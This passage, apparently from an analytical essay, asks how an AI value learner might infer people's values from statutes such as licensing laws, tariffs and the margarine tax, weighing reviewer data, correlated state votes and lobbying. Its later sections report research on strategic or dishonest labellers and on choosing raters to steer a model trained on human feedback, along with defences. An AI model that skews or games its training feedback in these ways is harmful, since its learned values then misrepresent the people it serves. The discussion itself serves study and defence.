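The three inputs come from slightly different sets of reviews, so the result should be checked against direct counts. If every review counts separately, a third of enacted licences followed a favourable review. If only the last review of each occupation counts, and distinct licences are left out, the share is 74 of 158, or 47 per cent. The first count is lower partly because it treats Colorado's licence for landscape architects, which reviewers rejected four times, as four unsupported licences.

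The ratio of the two enactment rates, 0.73 to 0.31 or about 2.4, is the most useful part of the calculation because a value learner can apply it to licences with different starting odds. Reviewers supported a licence in about 25 per cent of reviews of health occupations and 14 per cent of other reviews. If the ratio is the same for both groups, enactment raises those figures to 44 and 28 per cent. But the ratio probably overstates how informative a vote is in states without reviews, because legislators there had no review to follow and less help in telling good proposals from bad ones.

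Reviewers also make mistakes, and the estimates depend a good deal on which kind they make. Suppose they support 70 per cent of the licences customers need and 5 per cent of the rest, and that legislators know nothing about need beyond what reviewers tell them. The review records would then imply that 23 per cent of all proposals were needed, and about 35 per cent of enacted ones. If reviewers instead demand so much proof that they support only 40 per cent of the needed licences, the same records would imply that 43 per cent of proposals were needed, and about 52 per cent of enacted ones. The review data cannot show which assumption is closer to the truth. The method's main failure is that it replaces reliance on legislators' judgment with reliance on reviewers' judgment, which someone must then check against records of injuries or complaints.

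A reviewer's recommendation is also not enough to label a statute, because reviewers may reject a licence when customers choose well or when customers choose badly but a licence would not help, as with Colorado's dialysis technicians. When each review is counted separately, 41.5 per cent of enacted licences followed advice to adopt no new regulation, and about a quarter followed a recommendation for milder regulation or no recommendation. Reviewers had probably found a real problem in some of the cases where they recommended milder regulation. A value learner would therefore learn more from the reviewers' reasons than from a count of their recommendations.

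### Estimating how reliable each state is

A value learner would not need reviewers if it could work out from the statutes alone which legislatures tend to be right. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved a similar problem for patient records. Several observers may record the same fact about a patient differently, and nobody knows the true answer. The method starts with a guess at the truth, such as the majority's answer for each patient. It calculates how often each observer disagrees with that guess, gives more weight to observers who rarely disagree, and guesses again. It repeats these steps until the answers stop changing.

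For statutes, the observers would be states and the patients would be occupations. Each state's law would count as a vote on whether customers need protection from unlicensed practitioners. A state that often licensed occupations other states left unlicensed would be rated unreliable.

The standard version of this model assumes that observers make their mistakes independently. States copy their neighbours' licensing laws, and national associations lobby many legislatures at once, so the assumption is plainly false here. A formula from survey statistics shows how much this matters. If k votes each have the same variance v, and every pair has correlation r, the variance of their average is v(1 + (k − 1)r)/k. The average of n independent votes has variance v/n. Setting these equal gives the number of independent votes that the k votes are worth:

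n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With 48 states and a correlation of r = 0.3, n is 48 / (1 + 47 × 0.3), or about 3.2. Adding more states would hardly help, because n can never exceed 1/r, or about 3.3. The 0.3 is only an illustration, and with a correlation of 0.1, n would be about eight. The formula uses the correlation between states' errors, which the learner cannot measure without knowing which laws were errors. The correlation between the laws is a poor substitute, because every state may license surgeons for the same good reason.

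AI researchers have measured this effect on questions with known answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven model families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Better weighting of the models closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even when the weights were based on the correct answers. This suggests that a value learner should give much less weight to the fact that every state licenses barbers than it would if the states had decided independently.

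Reliability estimates can also make results less accurate when sources are correlated. In *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, Berti-Equille (2026) tested thirteen AI agents on exam questions. Six of them ran on the same weak model and usually agreed with one another. Dawid and Skene's method ranked these six as the most reliable because they agreed, and its answers were right 50 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for a simple majority vote. Counting agents that shared a model as roughly one vote raised accuracy to 72 per cent.

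A value learner could do the same with statutes that descend from one model bill, such as the 34 states' versions of the Uniform Small Loan Law. But Berti-Equille found that the correction usually reduced accuracy on three of the four tests when the largest group was also the best one. If each legislature had checked the evidence before copying its neighbour, treating them all as one vote would similarly discard information. Without some known answers, Berti-Equille could not find a way to tell whether the largest group was the best one. Looking for shared mistakes also fails when the copiers are in the majority, because the method then treats their answer as the truth.

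Picking the agent that was most accurate on 20 questions with known answers beat every way of combining the agents on three of the four tests. A value learner might similarly gain more from a few laws with direct evidence, such as deaths in childbirth or chemical tests of tonics, than from an elaborate model of 48 legislatures. But 20 such laws would be hard to find, and laws differ from one another more than exam questions do.

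### Estimating political weights and removing them

Trade economists try to explain each policy by who gained from it. They first estimate how a tariff changes people's incomes, then look for how much weight a lawmaker would have to give different people's incomes for the actual tariffs to be the lawmaker's best choice.

Suppose a slightly higher tariff would give one industry's workers another $10 million and cost everyone else $12 million. A lawmaker who stopped there must have valued a dollar for those workers at 1.2 times a dollar for anyone else. An economist who knows this weight can remove it by calculating the tariff that a lawmaker who valued everyone's dollars equally would have chosen. That tariff would be lower, at the point where another small increase would cost everyone else as much as it gave the workers.

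Goldberg and Maggi estimated a single weight on social welfare. Adão, Costinot and colleagues (2023), in *Why is Trade Not Free?*, used American tariffs in 2017 to estimate separate weights for different groups. They found that favouring some groups explained a significant part of the variation in tariffs, and that the weights differed mainly by industry and little by where people lived. According to a university research brief, BFI's *Why is Trade Not Free?* (2023), the policy placed only 8 per cent more weight on income in Idaho, the most favoured state, than on income in West Virginia, the least favoured. For a federal law, then, a value learner should probably give more attention to which industry gained than to which state its workers lived in.

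Applying the method to consumer protection statutes would require several strong assumptions. It would need an accurate measure of how much each law gave to or took from each group. Lawmakers would have to weigh the groups the same way on obscure bills as on prominent ones. They would also have to choose the laws that suited them best, but states almost never repeal a licensing requirement, so many statutes reflect what suited an earlier legislature.

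The hardest assumption concerns what lawmakers believed about consumers. Unlike a tariff, a licence may prevent consumers' mistakes, and the learner is trying to find out how much those mistakes matter. As the previous section showed, a voting record is consistent with any political weight if lawmakers' beliefs about mistakes can vary freely.

Outside evidence on a few laws would help to estimate the weight on welfare, ψ. In the earlier licence example, the bill passes if the value of the mistakes it prevents, m, is more than 3 − 10/ψ. Suppose injury records show that one such licence passed when m was 1 and another failed when m was 0, and that lawmakers knew this. Then ψ must lie between 3⅓ and 5. If a third licence passes and nobody has measured its m, the learner can conclude that lawmakers believed m was above a bound somewhere between 0 and 1. This doesn't show that the licence is worth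 having, which would require m to be more than 3. The method's main failure for consumer law is that it cannot identify the mistakes a particular law was meant to prevent, because even a good estimate of the weights shows only how far to trust a vote.

### Learning from the stated purpose

Legal scholars in the 1980s faced the related problem of how judges should apply an ambiguous statute if many statutes are bargains with interest groups. Jonathan Macey argued in 1986 that judges should take a law's stated public purpose at face value. Sponsors usually state a respectable purpose because they don't want to advertise who will profit. If judges interpret the law to serve that purpose, sponsors must either accept less than they bargained for or write the interest group's benefit openly into the bill, where opponents can see it.

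In 1984, Frank Easterbrook had suggested instead that judges could extend a law that served the general public to new cases in the same spirit, but should treat a special-interest law like a contract, enforcing the bargain and adding nothing to it. Posner saw less need for a change of method. In *Economics, Politics, and the Reading of Statutes and the Constitution*, he argued that courts had generally been realistic about legislation, and that an economic view of it makes their traditional way of reading statutes easier to understand.

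The two proposals lead a value learner to different conclusions about the margarine tax. A learner that followed Macey would take the tax's purpose to be preventing fraud. It would infer that people who paid for butter did not want margarine, and it would ignore the tax on properly labelled margarine. A learner that followed Easterbrook would read the tax narrowly and not extend it to other cheap foods. But the tax plainly covered labelled margarine, so the learner would still wrongly treat buying it as a mistake. Narrow reading also requires the learner to decide in advance which laws are special-interest bargains, and the usual signs of lobbying are unreliable.

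Macey's approach is better suited to learning, but stated purposes are often too general to be useful. The stated purpose of protecting mothers and babies confirms only that people want them to be safe. It does not settle the factual question of whether a counsellor with 52 hours of training is dangerous.

A bigger problem is that Macey's approach relies on a penalty for stating a false purpose. When a court interprets a law by its stated purpose, sponsors who gave a false one may lose some of what they lobbied for. A value learner's interpretation does not change what the law requires, so a trade association could give any purpose it liked and still get its licence.

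### How much influence is too much

Elhauge (1991), in *Does Interest Group Theory Justify More Intrusive Judicial Review?*, argued that nobody can call influence excessive without already having a view of what the law should be. Elhauge was opposing proposals to give courts a larger role in policing legislation, but the objection also applies to value learners that use any of these methods to remove excessive influence.

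In the earlier example, a rule was worth $10,000 to each practitioner and cost each consumer $3, so practitioners had far more reason to lobby. Someone who adds up the dollars may call this a distortion because consumers lose more in total. Someone else may think that people whose livelihoods are at stake deserve more say than people who would hardly notice the cost. Knowing how much each group lobbied does not settle this disagreement. A value learner therefore seems to face a circular problem, because choosing which statutes to trust as evidence of people's values requires already knowing those values.

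The best reply is that a value learner only needs to estimate whether the legislature would have passed the law even if customers had been choosing well, not whether a group had too much influence. If the law would have passed anyway, the vote is weak evidence that customers were making mistakes, however legitimate the lobbying was. Robinson thinks a legislature may adopt a licence to protect a profession's income, and a licence adopted for that reason is also weak evidence of mistakes.

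This reply works less well for political weights. To remove them, the learner has to replace them with another rule, such as counting every dollar equally, which is itself a view about what the law should be. Adão and colleagues' weights may partly reflect lobbying and partly a sincere public wish to protect certain workers, and setting all the weights equal would remove both influences.

Calling a choice a mistake also requires a standard. A shopper who paid for butter and took home margarine was mistaken by her own standard, so identifying her mistake doesn't require a theory of good law. A borrower who pays 42 per cent interest may approve of the loan when she takes it out and regret it a year later. Elhauge's objection has much more force here, because someone has to decide which of her opinions counts.

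Elhauge also disputed that interest group theory shows litigation to be less defective than politics, and considered how interest groups influence the appointment of judges. Interest groups might also influence anyone a value learner relies on to judge statutes. Sunrise reviewers, for example, may have given in to some advocates just because they persisted.

### When lobbyists know the rule

If AI systems start to use statutes as labels, and those labels affect which products or advisers the systems recommend, trade associations will have a new reason to make their bills look less self-interested. They could leave out the grandfather clause, reword a model bill in each state to hide the copying, or recruit a consumer group as a co-sponsor.

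Giving extra weight to licences that consumers requested is a sensible rule for a value learner, but it could fail if industry groups recruited consumer partners for even a small share of their requests. In the sunrise data, consumers made 14 of the 405 requests with a named source, only 5 of them jointly with an industry group. Industry groups made about 336. If they recruited a consumer partner for a tenth of these, about 48 requests would have consumer support, but industry would be behind 39 of them, so the rule would mostly reward industry groups.

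Researchers have begun to study the same problem in AI models that learn from human feedback. Annotators compare a model's outputs, and the model learns to produce what they prefer. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes annotators as strategic once they understand how their answers are combined. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), annotators may also have ideological motives, and the way a platform hires them affects whose preferences it observes.

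In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved that a single dishonest labeller can make one existing method perform almost arbitrarily badly. In their example, the labeller disagrees with everyone else and gains influence by exaggerating a preference about something nobody cares about. They also proved that, in the worst case, a method that never rewards lying achieves only 1/k of the welfare that the best policy would, where k is the number of labellers. This is because such a method must in effect let one fixed person decide or always choose between the same two options.

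The remedy allows a small incentive to lie in exchange for much better results. It estimates each labeller's preferences separately, takes the median, and allows cautiously for errors in the estimates. If five people report 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5, the mean is 3.4 and the median is 3. If the last person reports 100 instead, the mean rises to 22.4 but the median stays at 3. The guarantees depend on assumptions about the available policies and on having enough data from each labeller.

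A single legislature that passed an extreme law would likewise have little effect on the median of state laws. But if a national association got the same bill through 30 of the 48 states, the median state would be one of those 30. Taking the median therefore corrects for exaggeration only if the learner has also corrected for copying.

Lobbyists may not need to lie. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) showed that whoever assigns the questions can steer a model trained on the answers, even when everyone answers honestly. One experiment used 48 people's existing ratings of hazards in road videos to simulate a process in which each person rated 18 videos and each video got three ratings. It used people's past ratings to predict who would find which videos dangerous. Choosing raters to push the scores up raised the trained model's ratings by 3.6 points out of 100, and choosing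 them to push the scores down lowered the ratings by 3.5. The share of videos that the model flagged as highly hazardous rose by 12.5 percentage points in the first case and fell by 9.5 in the second. Similar tests on the safety of chatbot replies gave much less consistent results, with increases in flagged replies ranging from 5 to 63 points.

This resembles what happened in Illinois, where the bill's sponsor heard about chatbots from therapists. The therapists may have been entirely truthful, but they mostly saw cases where chatbots had failed. Liu and colleagues reduced the steering in the video experiment by fixing some assignments in advance, without using people's past ratings. A legislature could similarly choose some of its witnesses at random from a product's users. A value learner cannot change who testified, but it can check whether all the witnesses came from one side.

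Another possible defence is to keep the rule for discounting statutes secret, so that lobbyists don't know how to exploit it. In the model in *Network Intervention by Polling Strategic Agents* (2026), people who do not know whether overstating or understating a preference would help them may prefer to tell the truth, even without payments, because they would regret guessing wrong. But participants who act on a single best guess still misreport. Lobbyists would probably be harder to deter, since they know which way they want to push, and making a bill look more public-spirited would hardly hurt it under any rule. A secret rule would also sacrifice the openness that makes law attractive as a source of values.

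It would be safer to base the discount on evidence that is hard to fake, such as injury records from before the law or tests that outsiders can repeat. Interest groups would adapt to this too, but mostly by looking for real evidence of harm, which would be useful even though they would still choose which harms to look for.

Older statutes, such as the margarine tax, are safer in one respect, because they were not written with a value learner in mind. But the tax's supporters still had to persuade voters, and they talked about fraud as well as the price of butter.
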